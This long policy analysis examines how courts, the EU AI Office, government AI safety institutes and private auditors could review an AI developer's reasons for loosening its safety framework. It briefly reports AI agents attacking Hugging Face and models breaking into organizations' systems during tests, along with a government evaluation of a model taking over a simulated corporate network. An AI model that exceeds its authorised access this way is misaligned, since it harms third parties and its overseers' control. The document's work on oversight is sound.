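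A developer would have a stronger constitutional objection if a judge required it to discuss alternatives and answer critics, as courts require of government agencies, than if the judge asked only what facts had prompted the change. Judges often interpret a law in a way that avoids a constitutional problem, which would help a developer defend a short justification.

### Federal preemption

Congress could abolish the state duties to justify a change, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. It has come under pressure to do so, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

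President Trump signed an executive order later that year to block state AI safety laws, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and it threatened to withhold some broadband funding. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order. The task force would need to persuade a court that SB 53 conflicts with a federal statute or is unconstitutional. It could argue that California is regulating companies nationwide, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the farms were in other states.

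By the autumn of 2026, Congress had not passed a law to override the state rules. In September, Bonta told TheWrap in *Rob Bonta* that inaction in Washington left more of the work to states and that he wanted more regulators. Some in the industry also support stronger state rules. In August, three months before California sued it, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company also suggested that state laws could become the model for a national standard.

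If Congress displaced only state laws about frontier AI, it would end the duty to publish a justification for changing a safety framework, but it might leave in place the general laws against deception and public nuisance. Attorneys general could then still sue a developer over what it had said about safety. A developer that wanted to avoid such suits could loosen its framework without giving reasons.

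## The EU AI Office and the courts above it

A developer that sells its models in Europe might still have to give reasons there even if every American duty to explain disappeared. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

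The EU has two layers of review. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), judges the developer. If the Commission then fines the developer or restricts its model, the developer can challenge that decision in the EU courts. The judges would ask whether the Commission's decision was good enough, so they might never rule directly on the developer's justification.

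### The reasons a developer must record

The detailed rules on safety frameworks are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

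Under Measure 1.3 of that chapter, a signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. This applies to every update, whereas California's SB 53 covers only material ones, so a company cannot avoid explaining a change by calling it minor. Under Measure 1.4, the company must show the AI Office the unredacted updated framework within five business days of the update receiving any approvals the company's own rules require.

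The public may see much less. Measure 10.2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full online, requires a signatory to publish a summary of its framework and updates only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. The measure does not explicitly require the summary to include the changelog, so an outside researcher who could spot a mistake in the company's reasons may never read them.

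The word "why" sets no higher standard than California's word "justification", and by itself it might allow one vague sentence. Other parts of the chapter would make that sentence harder to defend:

- The framework must justify the criteria it uses to decide which risks are acceptable. A company that raises a threshold therefore has to defend the new level as well as explain the change.
- The framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art" after an update.
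- At least once every 12 months, the company must assess whether the framework suits its models and its plans for the coming year. It must also record any occasions on which it broke the framework, and why.
- For each new model, the company must send the Office a Model Report with a "detailed justification" for accepting the risks. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

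Suppose a developer relaxes its biological-weapons threshold because its model cannot guide a novice through a laboratory step. The developer could state in its Model Report that a novice's success at that step would undermine its reasoning. If a later trial showed novices succeeding with the model's help, the developer would have to update the report, and the Office could tell without a virologist that the original reason had failed.

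The Code is weaker on timing. A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but the chapter sets no clear waiting period for later updates. A company could approve a looser threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and send the Office its changelog the following Monday. The Model Report would normally be due by the release date, so the Office would know something about the company's reasoning but would have no time to object before the release.

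As in California, a developer might also avoid the duty by keeping its stronger commitments in a separate voluntary policy, if the Office accepted a less demanding document as the developer's framework.

### From a request for information to a recall

The Office has other ways to ask about such a policy. *Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission request the documents a company must keep under the Act, plus any other information necessary to assess whether the company complies. The Commission must state the request's purpose, a deadline and the possible fines, and the company "shall supply" what it asks for. After a change to a framework, the Office could request the tests behind the change and any results the company left out. It could probably also ask about promises in a voluntary policy if they affect how the company manages systemic risk.

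If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code.

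The Commission can then request changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a company to:

- take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the Act
- add safeguards, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk"
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

Articles 53 and 54 deal mainly with documentation, copyright and the company's representative in the EU. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is in Article 55, which the provision does not mention. So if a company's new framework seemed too weak, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate a model before it could request better safeguards. Oddly, the power to recall a model does not require an evaluation, though any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could also fine the company for breaching Article 55 without requesting any measure.

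Article 93 also allows a gentler approach. If a company promises, during talks with the Office, to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. The Commission could use this power to hold a developer to a promise to restore an old safeguard if a later test went badly.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to a company that refuses to provide information or access. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

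That is far more than the $1 million maximum in California, but it may not deter a company by itself. Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days' sales. If a company thinks it has a 25% chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine is less than three days' sales. If releasing a model early gains a developer two weeks' sales, as in the California example, the gain would exceed the fine even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum. The maximum is also based on the previous year's turnover, so if a company's sales have since doubled, it is only about five and a half days of current sales. The threat of losing the European market for a model is probably a stronger deterrent.

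### How strict the Office can be

The AI Act does not specify how bad a justification must be before the Office may reject it. But because the Act regulates the risk itself, the Office can make its own judgment about whether a company has done enough. Its review could therefore be much stricter than hard-look review.

For signatories, the Code also defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and the state of the art as going beyond best practice. It recognizes the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act before scientists have established how serious a danger is. However, it lets each company define its own risk tiers and calls for scrutiny proportionate to the risk.

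EU review would differ most from American review on an argument like Anthropic's, that a pause is pointless if rivals carry on. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. It makes no exception for companies with careless rivals, so the Office could treat a forecast about competitors as irrelevant, however well supported. Anthropic could reply that the Code lets it define what is acceptable, and that a risk which would exist anyway does not stem from its model. The Code's wording does not clearly rule out that reading.

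The Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which says formal powers may follow where these are not sufficient. Such talks may persuade a company to improve its framework long before a formal case could. But they are private, so outsiders can't easily judge how rigorously the Office questions the company.

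Christoph reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories of the Code "increased trust", while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta is the best-known company that did not sign. A non-signatory does not have to write a changelog, but it must show by some other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission must also take a signatory's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

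Some extra trust in signatories is reasonable, because they have already agreed to hand over documents that the Office would otherwise have to request. But signing the Code in 2025 is no evidence that a change made in 2026 is sound. If the Office read signatories' changelogs less critically, a company could sign the Code and then loosen its framework with less scrutiny than a rival that had not signed would face.

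### Access on paper

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, sets out how evaluations and fine proceedings work. It gives the European Commission access that few outside researchers have ever had. A request may cover the model's source code, its weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and alter the system while it runs. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the company must ensure that technical constraints do not seriously hinder the evaluation.

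The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the company could learn which questions the evaluators asked and train its next model to do well on them. It might also work out what the Commission suspects and prepare its defense.

The regulation also sets rules for who may act as an independent expert. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the company under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout their appointment. The developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objections clearly prove that the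 expert does not qualify.

In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before completing a full investigation. It can base them on a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the company appears at first sight to have broken the law. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission could block the release of a dangerous model while the Office was still reviewing the company's reasons for loosening its safety framework.

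Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The company receives every document that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A limited number of the company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, except for the Commission's and the scientific panel's internal documents.

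On paper, these rules and the Code would remove much of the developer's informational advantage.

| What the developer knows | How the Commission could learn it | What might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Model Reports outline the company's plans for developing a model over the next six months | A model that the company uses only internally may fall outside the Act |
| Training details | Model Reports, source code and employee-level access | Details that the company itself did not record |
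| Internal incidents | Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Smaller failures, unless the Office asks |
| Discarded test results | Model Reports must include all relevant results and random samples of the model's answers | Results that the company considers irrelevant |
| Commercial motives | Requests for information | Memos that nobody at the Commission knows to ask for |

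Motives and internal disagreements are probably the hardest things for the Commission to uncover. Employee-level access covers the model but not the company's email. The Commission can request a memo, but Articles 91 to 93 do not let it search a developer's offices, though it can in competition cases. An American court that takes testimony under oath might therefore learn more about why executives approved a change, while the Commission would learn more about what the model can do.

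### Too few people to use the access

The Commission needs skilled people to make use of a model's weights. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. At the time, the Commission said the entire Office had more than 125 staff, many of whom did other work, such as promoting AI research. The chairs praised the staff but warned that constant deadlines left nobody free to follow developments in frontier AI. They also wanted the Commission to recruit as aggressively as the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays more and hires faster, although it has no law to enforce.

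The chairs drafted the chapter assuming that its obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A unit of 100 people would then have between 7 and 20 for each company, covering every model, incident and framework. That might be enough to examine a few important changes closely. However, the chairs also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. The Office would then have to spread the same people much more thinly unless the Commission raised the threshold.

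In May 2026, Christoph still described the unit that oversees these models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites the research group Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. The scientific panel adds 60 outside experts, but they advise the Office rather than run its daily work. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

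The independence rules could make the shortage of evaluators worse. People become good at testing frontier models by working with developers, often under contract, and the Commission must now treat such contracts as a reason to doubt an evaluator's independence. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, so the Commission can still choose an experienced evaluator who once worked for a rival company, but it would have to defend that choice if the developer objected.

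### The first enforcement steps

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Each was titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may ignore a "simple" request, but Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to answer, and Article 101 allows fines if they don't.

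Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and post-release monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, the weekend Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn. The Commission did not name the recipients and described the requests as a step that can precede formal investigations, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

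The requests followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organizations' systems during tests. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for AI companies to "get their house in order". He also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies in October and that the requests were not a finding that anyone had broken the law.

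As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer, ordered a recall or begun a formal evaluation under these powers. It also has not publicly challenged a company's reasons for loosening a safety framework. The August questions about evaluations and monitoring could still lead to such a challenge, since a company's answers may show that it has stopped doing something it once promised in its framework.

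### What the EU judges check

A developer that loses before the Commission can ask the General Court to annul the decision, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. For complex technical or economic assessments, the judges look for manifest error. They check whether the Commission followed the proper procedure, gave reasons and got its facts right, and whether it plainly misjudged the evidence or misused its power, but they do not replace its assessment with their own. This standard is roughly the EU's counterpart to *Baltimore Gas*, though the judges can examine more than the phrase "manifest error" suggests.

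In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university had bought an electron microscope from a Japanese company and wanted to import it duty-free. EU rules allowed this only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. On the advice of a group of experts, the Commission decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent. The Court of Justice ruled that because the Commission has latitude on technical questions, it must respect procedural safeguards. It has to examine every relevant aspect of a case carefully and impartially, let the affected person respond, and give adequate reasons for its decision. The Commission had failed to do all three. There was no evidence that its experts knew enough about the scientific fields in which the university would use the microscope.

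If the AI Office rejected a developer's new biological-weapons threshold on the advice of experts who had no ties to the industry but knew little about virology, the developer could argue that the Commission had not examined the case properly. The Commission therefore needs experts who are both independent and competent, and there may be very few of them.

The EU institutions did better in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). In 1998, the Council of the EU had banned the use of virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic, in animal feed to promote growth. It feared that bacteria would become resistant to related drugs used to treat people. The judges upheld the ban even though the EU's own scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk. They held that public authorities may act before scientists have proved a danger, as long as the risk is more than hypothetical and the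 authorities rely on the best scientific assessment that the circumstances allow. Authorities that depart from their advisers' opinion must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

The judges also distinguished scientific advice from the political decision about how much risk society should accept, which scientists have no democratic mandate to make. A frontier developer has no such mandate either, so under *Pfizer* the Commission has good grounds to reject a company's view of acceptable risk while still taking its test results seriously.

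In *Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a Commission decision based on a prediction. The Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, the leading maker of drinks cartons, and Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles, because it predicted that the merged company would use its power over cartons to dominate the market for bottling equipment. The Court accepted that the Commission has some discretion on economic questions, but held that judges must check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it is complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. A forecast needs particularly good evidence when it depends on a long and uncertain chain of events.

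This is almost the reverse of the line in *Baltimore Gas* that judges should be most deferential about predictions at the frontiers of science. If the Commission withdrew a model because it thought a weaker safeguard would probably lead to cyberattacks, the developer would cite *Tetra Laval* and demand evidence for each step. The Commission would cite *Pfizer*. *Pfizer* seems closer because it concerned a possible danger to the public rather than the future of a market. Under either case, the Commission would need a careful written analysis.

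The courts have more freedom over fines. Article 101 gives them unlimited jurisdiction, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine if they think another amount is right, without first finding a manifest error. They review the finding that a company broke the law more narrowly, but the Court of Justice said in 2011, in cases about a copper-tube cartel, that judges cannot use the Commission's discretion as a reason to skip an in-depth review of the law and the facts.

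### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Suppose a developer relaxes a threshold after biology tests whose results experts could reasonably read as either reassuring or alarming, and the developer says they are reassuring. If California's attorney general sued over that statement, a judge might find it reasonable, and the developer would win.

In Europe, the Commission could adopt the alarming reading of the evidence and require stronger safeguards. The judges would then ask whether the Commission had made a manifest error. Its reading is also reasonable, so it would probably win. The evidence and the degree of judicial deference are much the same as in California, but there the company gets the benefit of the doubt. In Europe the Commission gets it, and the court need not defer to the developer at all.

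That advantage disappears if the Commission defers to the developer. An understaffed AI Office might accept the reassuring reading for lack of time or skill to test it, and the case would then probably never reach a court. To challenge an EU decision addressed to someone else, a person must usually show that it affects them directly and individually, a test the courts have interpreted narrowly since the 1960s. A campaign group worried about biological weapons would probably not pass that test.

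Companies that build products on a developer's model are in a slightly better position. They can complain to the Office about the developer, and if the complaint leads to proceedings, Regulation 2026/1755 lets them comment before the Commission closes the case. But their business often depends on the developer, and a looser framework may get them a more capable model sooner.

The courts can also be slow. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominant position, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because of flaws in the Commission's economic analysis. A Commission decision normally stays in force during a challenge unless the court suspends it, so a developer could not keep a recalled model on the market just by suing. But if the Commission recalled a model by mistake, the developer might have replaced that model several times before a court annulled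 the recall.

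## Government AI safety institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and its smaller American counterpart probably know more about frontier models than any other public bodies, because leading developers let them test models before release. Neither government created its institute to judge a company's reasons for changing its safety commitments, and the UK institute cannot require anything of developers. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a developer's model but, unlike the UK institute, has few people who can test one.

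### Two institutes with no powers of their own

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament gives it the power to inspect anything. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, but these are only promises to cooperate. The July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is voluntary and not legally binding.

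The institute has more than 100 technical staff. It publishes some of its results but withholds details that could help an attacker. The government said when it launched the institute that the tests would not certify any system as safe.

The Biden administration set up the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name fits a September 2026 order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as described in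 ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

The US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

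### Testing a model and judging a reason

Test results from a government AI safety institute can support or undermine only part of a developer's justification for changing its safety commitments. The institute's tests measure what a model can do and how easily someone can get around its safeguards. The justification explains why the company chose one rule over another, given what it knew at the time. For example, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it changed a document but not its models, so an institute could have tested Claude the day before and the day after and found no difference.

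In April 2026 the British institute published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In one test, the model had to take over a simulated corporate network in a 32-step attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had succeeded. But nobody was defending the network, and the institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

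Suppose a developer relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards for a model with exactly these results, and its justification made the six claims below.

| Claim in the justification | What the evaluation could show |
|---|---|
| "The model cannot take over a corporate network on its own" | False, at least for a weakly defended network |
| "It could not break into a well-defended company" | Nothing either way |
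| "Our new safeguard works as well as the old one" | Nothing, because this test measured the model's abilities; the institute could test the safeguards separately |
| "We ran thorough tests before we made the change" | Nothing about the company's own tests, though very different results would be a reason to ask for them |
| "Competitors will soon have models this capable" | How far behind the other models were that the institute had tested, but not what their developers will do next |
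| "The benefits justify the remaining risk" | Nothing, because this is a value judgment |

Even the first answer would not settle whether the model had crossed the threshold if the developer's framework had set it at success in half of all attempts, because ten attempts are too few. A model with a true success rate of 50% has about a 17% chance of succeeding three times or fewer in ten attempts. An institute's staff would see this problem at once, but a judge might treat 30% as a precise measurement.

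Anthropic knows its own models far better than any outsider does, but it cannot test its rivals' unreleased models. An institute that tests several companies' models under the same conditions can check Anthropic's claim that rivals are close behind and have weaker safeguards. This would check much of the factual basis for Anthropic's argument about collective action, but it would not show what those rivals, or their governments, would do if Anthropic paused.

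### What nine other industries do

Many industries have had to decide whether government staff or private firms should check dangerous products. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at nine such arrangements for guidance on AI. They started with sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure, kept those with especially fast innovation (measured by patents), and picked typical products or security systems within them. The nine cases were:

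- the airworthiness of civil aircraft
- medical software
- radio devices
- the annual reports of public companies
- the riskiness of financial securities
- large online platforms
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, on power grids and at government contractors

All were American except the online platforms, for which they used EU rules.

They divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work where:

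- an accident could badly hurt outsiders
- experts did not understand the risks well
- a company's claims were expensive to verify
- the audit involved sensitive information

Public bodies also did more where a few companies dominated the market, probably because there were fewer audits to do. They were heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

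The measurements behind this pattern are rough. For example, Stein and colleagues estimated how uncertain an industry's risks are partly from the length of its technical standards and the share still in draft, and they estimated public concern by counting Google News results. They state, "We do not measure audit effectiveness directly", and instead assume that an arrangement works when the auditor suits the industry's conditions.

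An industry's usual way of checking its products may not be a good one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need deep access to a model or involve sensitive information. They would leave audits of a company's governance, including its risk thresholds and procedures, mainly to private firms under public oversight. A changed safety framework involves both kinds of review, so government testers could check the biology results behind a new threshold while a private auditor checked whether the company had followed its own procedure for making the change.

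But the argument for private governance audits applies less well to a changed safety framework than to most corporate documents. Stein and colleagues make that argument because the audit methods are fairly mature and disclosing the information would seldom harm the public. There is no established method for judging a developer's reasons for moving a threshold, and its justification might contain test results that would interest someone trying to build a weapon.

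They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US might need hundreds of staff for audits, with up to a dozen people examining a single threat. They call this a rough first attempt because they scaled other regulators' staffing to the AI industry's revenue, which may be a poor guide to how many audits the industry needs. Even so, the center's budget looks small by comparison. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers. At a dozen people per threat, they could examine three threats at a time, perhaps biology, hacking and loss of control for one model from one company.

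### Access by invitation

An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to soften its criticism. If it published a report calling a developer's justification weak, the developer could give it less time with the next model or none at all. Even an honest institute might therefore choose gentler wording or decide that a particular question is outside its remit.

An institute could help by publishing a list of the models it asked to test and the dates it received access. Readers could then draw their own conclusions from a refusal. This would take no technical skill, but a company might respond by cooperating only on condition of secrecy.

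The American center also has to consider the White House. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

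Both could happen. Political control does not by itself disqualify a reviewer, since the highway safety agency in the airbag case also answered to a president. But that agency had to publish its reasons, and insurers could sue when the reasons were bad. Outsiders cannot challenge advice that the center gives privately to the White House. The administration has also used the center's work to make political arguments. When the center published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited it as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

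Both institutes face a problem with staff who move between them and AI developers. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that a credible evaluator has to hire from frontier developers because few people elsewhere have the expertise, so it needs rules on recusal, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Recusal is harder in a small organization. If the center had two virologists and one had helped to write the threshold under review, the other would have to review it alone.

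Government evaluators have access to secret intelligence, an advantage that private reviewers cannot easily match. A threshold for biological weapons depends on what real attackers can already do, which intelligence agencies may know. However, Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use such information in tests do not exist in usable form. Also, if the center rejected a company's new threshold because of a classified report, the company could not answer the report and the public could not judge who was right.

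### Proposals in Washington

In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme to require licenses, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

OpenAI proposed something stricter the same month. Under its blueprint, which Khan annotates, developers would have to submit the most capable models to the center for evaluation before release. The center could recommend safeguards but could not block the model. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation regulation, in which the government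 could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

Members of Congress have a range of proposals of their own.

| Proposal | The government's role | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill to put the center into law | Authorizes $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | None reported | The House science committee approved it unanimously in June |
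| FRONTIER Act | Requires incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments | The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk" | Under revision in the House |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews models before release, for 30 days plus a possible 30 more | Release would generally depend on adopting the NSA's recommendations, unless the review ran late | Introduced November 10 and sent to two House committees |
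| Senator Warner's SAFE AI Act | NIST leads a process to test and verify models | None reported | Part of a framework he released in July |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | NIST writes standards; government and independent experts test continuously | Independent audits would come before release | Published October 7 |

The bill to put the center into law would give it a firmer legal basis, though perhaps not enough money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. At the invented cost of $250,000 per specialist, $20 million would pay for 80 people and $100 million for 400, so only the larger sum would cover the hundreds of staff in Stein and colleagues' estimate.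 Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. That power would rarely apply to a changed safety commitment, because a looser threshold may make a disaster more likely over several years without making one imminent.

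None of these proposals appears to ask a federal body to review a developer's reasons for changing its framework. The two senators' plans, the second described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, are mainly about standards and testing. OpenAI's blueprint may come closest, because a developer would have to answer the center's findings in public, much as an agency must answer important objections. If the center warned that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and the company later relaxed its biology threshold without mentioning the warning, any reader could spot the omission.

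Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, so California's requirement that developers justify changes might survive. President Trump could still veto any of these bills.

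### Advice or a veto

The argument for letting an institute block a model, or a change to a framework, is that other remedies may come too late. A developer required to disclose a warning could still ignore it. Khan points out that liability after a catastrophe does not undo the harm.

An institute with a veto would need enough staff to use it. Suppose the center's 40 specialists could review one model a month, while five developers each released one every two months. Under OpenAI's proposal, three of every five models would then be released without a finished review. Khan objects that such a rule constrains developers least when the evaluator is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. An extension would help with a temporary rush, but if the center were permanently short of staff, the queue would keep growing.

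A veto over changes to frameworks would also require an institute to decide how much risk the public should accept, which is not a technical question. An elected government would normally settle it through a law or a public rule that people could challenge. If the center's staff answered informally to the White House, the White House could use the veto to reward friendly companies or punish critical ones. And an institute that had advised a developer on its safeguards would be judging changes to its own advice.

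The case for using an institute as an adviser is much stronger. A court or regulator could ask it whether the developer's tests support the company's conclusion, what the tests left out, and whether a better test was practical. It could also ask whether competent specialists could reasonably read the results as the company did, which is close to what California's exception for reasonable statements requires a judge to decide. The court or regulator would still decide whether the company had explained itself adequately. Written, public answers would let the developer and outside researchers point out mistakes. The institute would supply much of the expertise a court lacks, since its staff understand the tests and do not work for any of the parties.

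California would have difficulty getting that advice from the American center. Commerce Department rules generally require employees to get approval before they testify about their work in other people's lawsuits. The attorney general would therefore need permission from an administration that has tried to block state AI laws. Without that permission, he would have to rely on what the center had already published, and it has stopped publishing its reports.

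## Private auditors and outside evaluators

California's attorney general could also seek technical help outside government. Several companies and nonprofits test frontier models or check what developers say about them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and in September 2026 six technology companies promised in a White House accord to use outside auditors. Under most such arrangements, the developer picks and often pays the auditor, which makes a favorable report harder to trust.

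### What an audit conclusion means

An auditor checks something against a set of criteria, using the evidence it has seen. In a financial audit, it checks a company's accounts against accounting rules. A company that has wasted its money can still pass if its accounts record the spending correctly.

Suppose a developer's framework requires a committee to read the latest test results and approve any change to a threshold. The committee approves a looser threshold for biological weapons, and the company publishes its reasons. An auditor could look into any of these questions:

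- Did the committee read the results and approve the change? The minutes and a few interviews would probably show this.
- Do the results support what the company published about them? The auditor would need the test data and someone who could interpret it.
- Was it right to loosen the threshold? The auditor would need a standard for how much risk is acceptable, and no law or profession has supplied one.

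Auditors are best equipped to check whether the committee followed procedure, which they would do by reading its minutes. But a committee can follow every step and still make a bad decision. If the company then announced that an independent auditor had confirmed its compliance, many readers would assume the auditor approved of the new threshold.

Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance. An auditor giving reasonable assurance tests enough evidence to state an opinion, such as that the company followed its framework in all important respects. Limited assurance takes less work, often mainly interviews and a search for anything unusual, and the auditor reports only that it found nothing to suggest the company had broken its framework.

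An auditor's report that it found no skipped safety reviews can be much better evidence of compliance if the auditor checked more cases. Suppose a framework requires a safety review before every update to a model, and staff skipped the review for 10 of last year's 200 updates. An auditor who checks 10 updates at random has a 59% chance of missing every skipped review, while one who checks 60 has less than a 3% chance.

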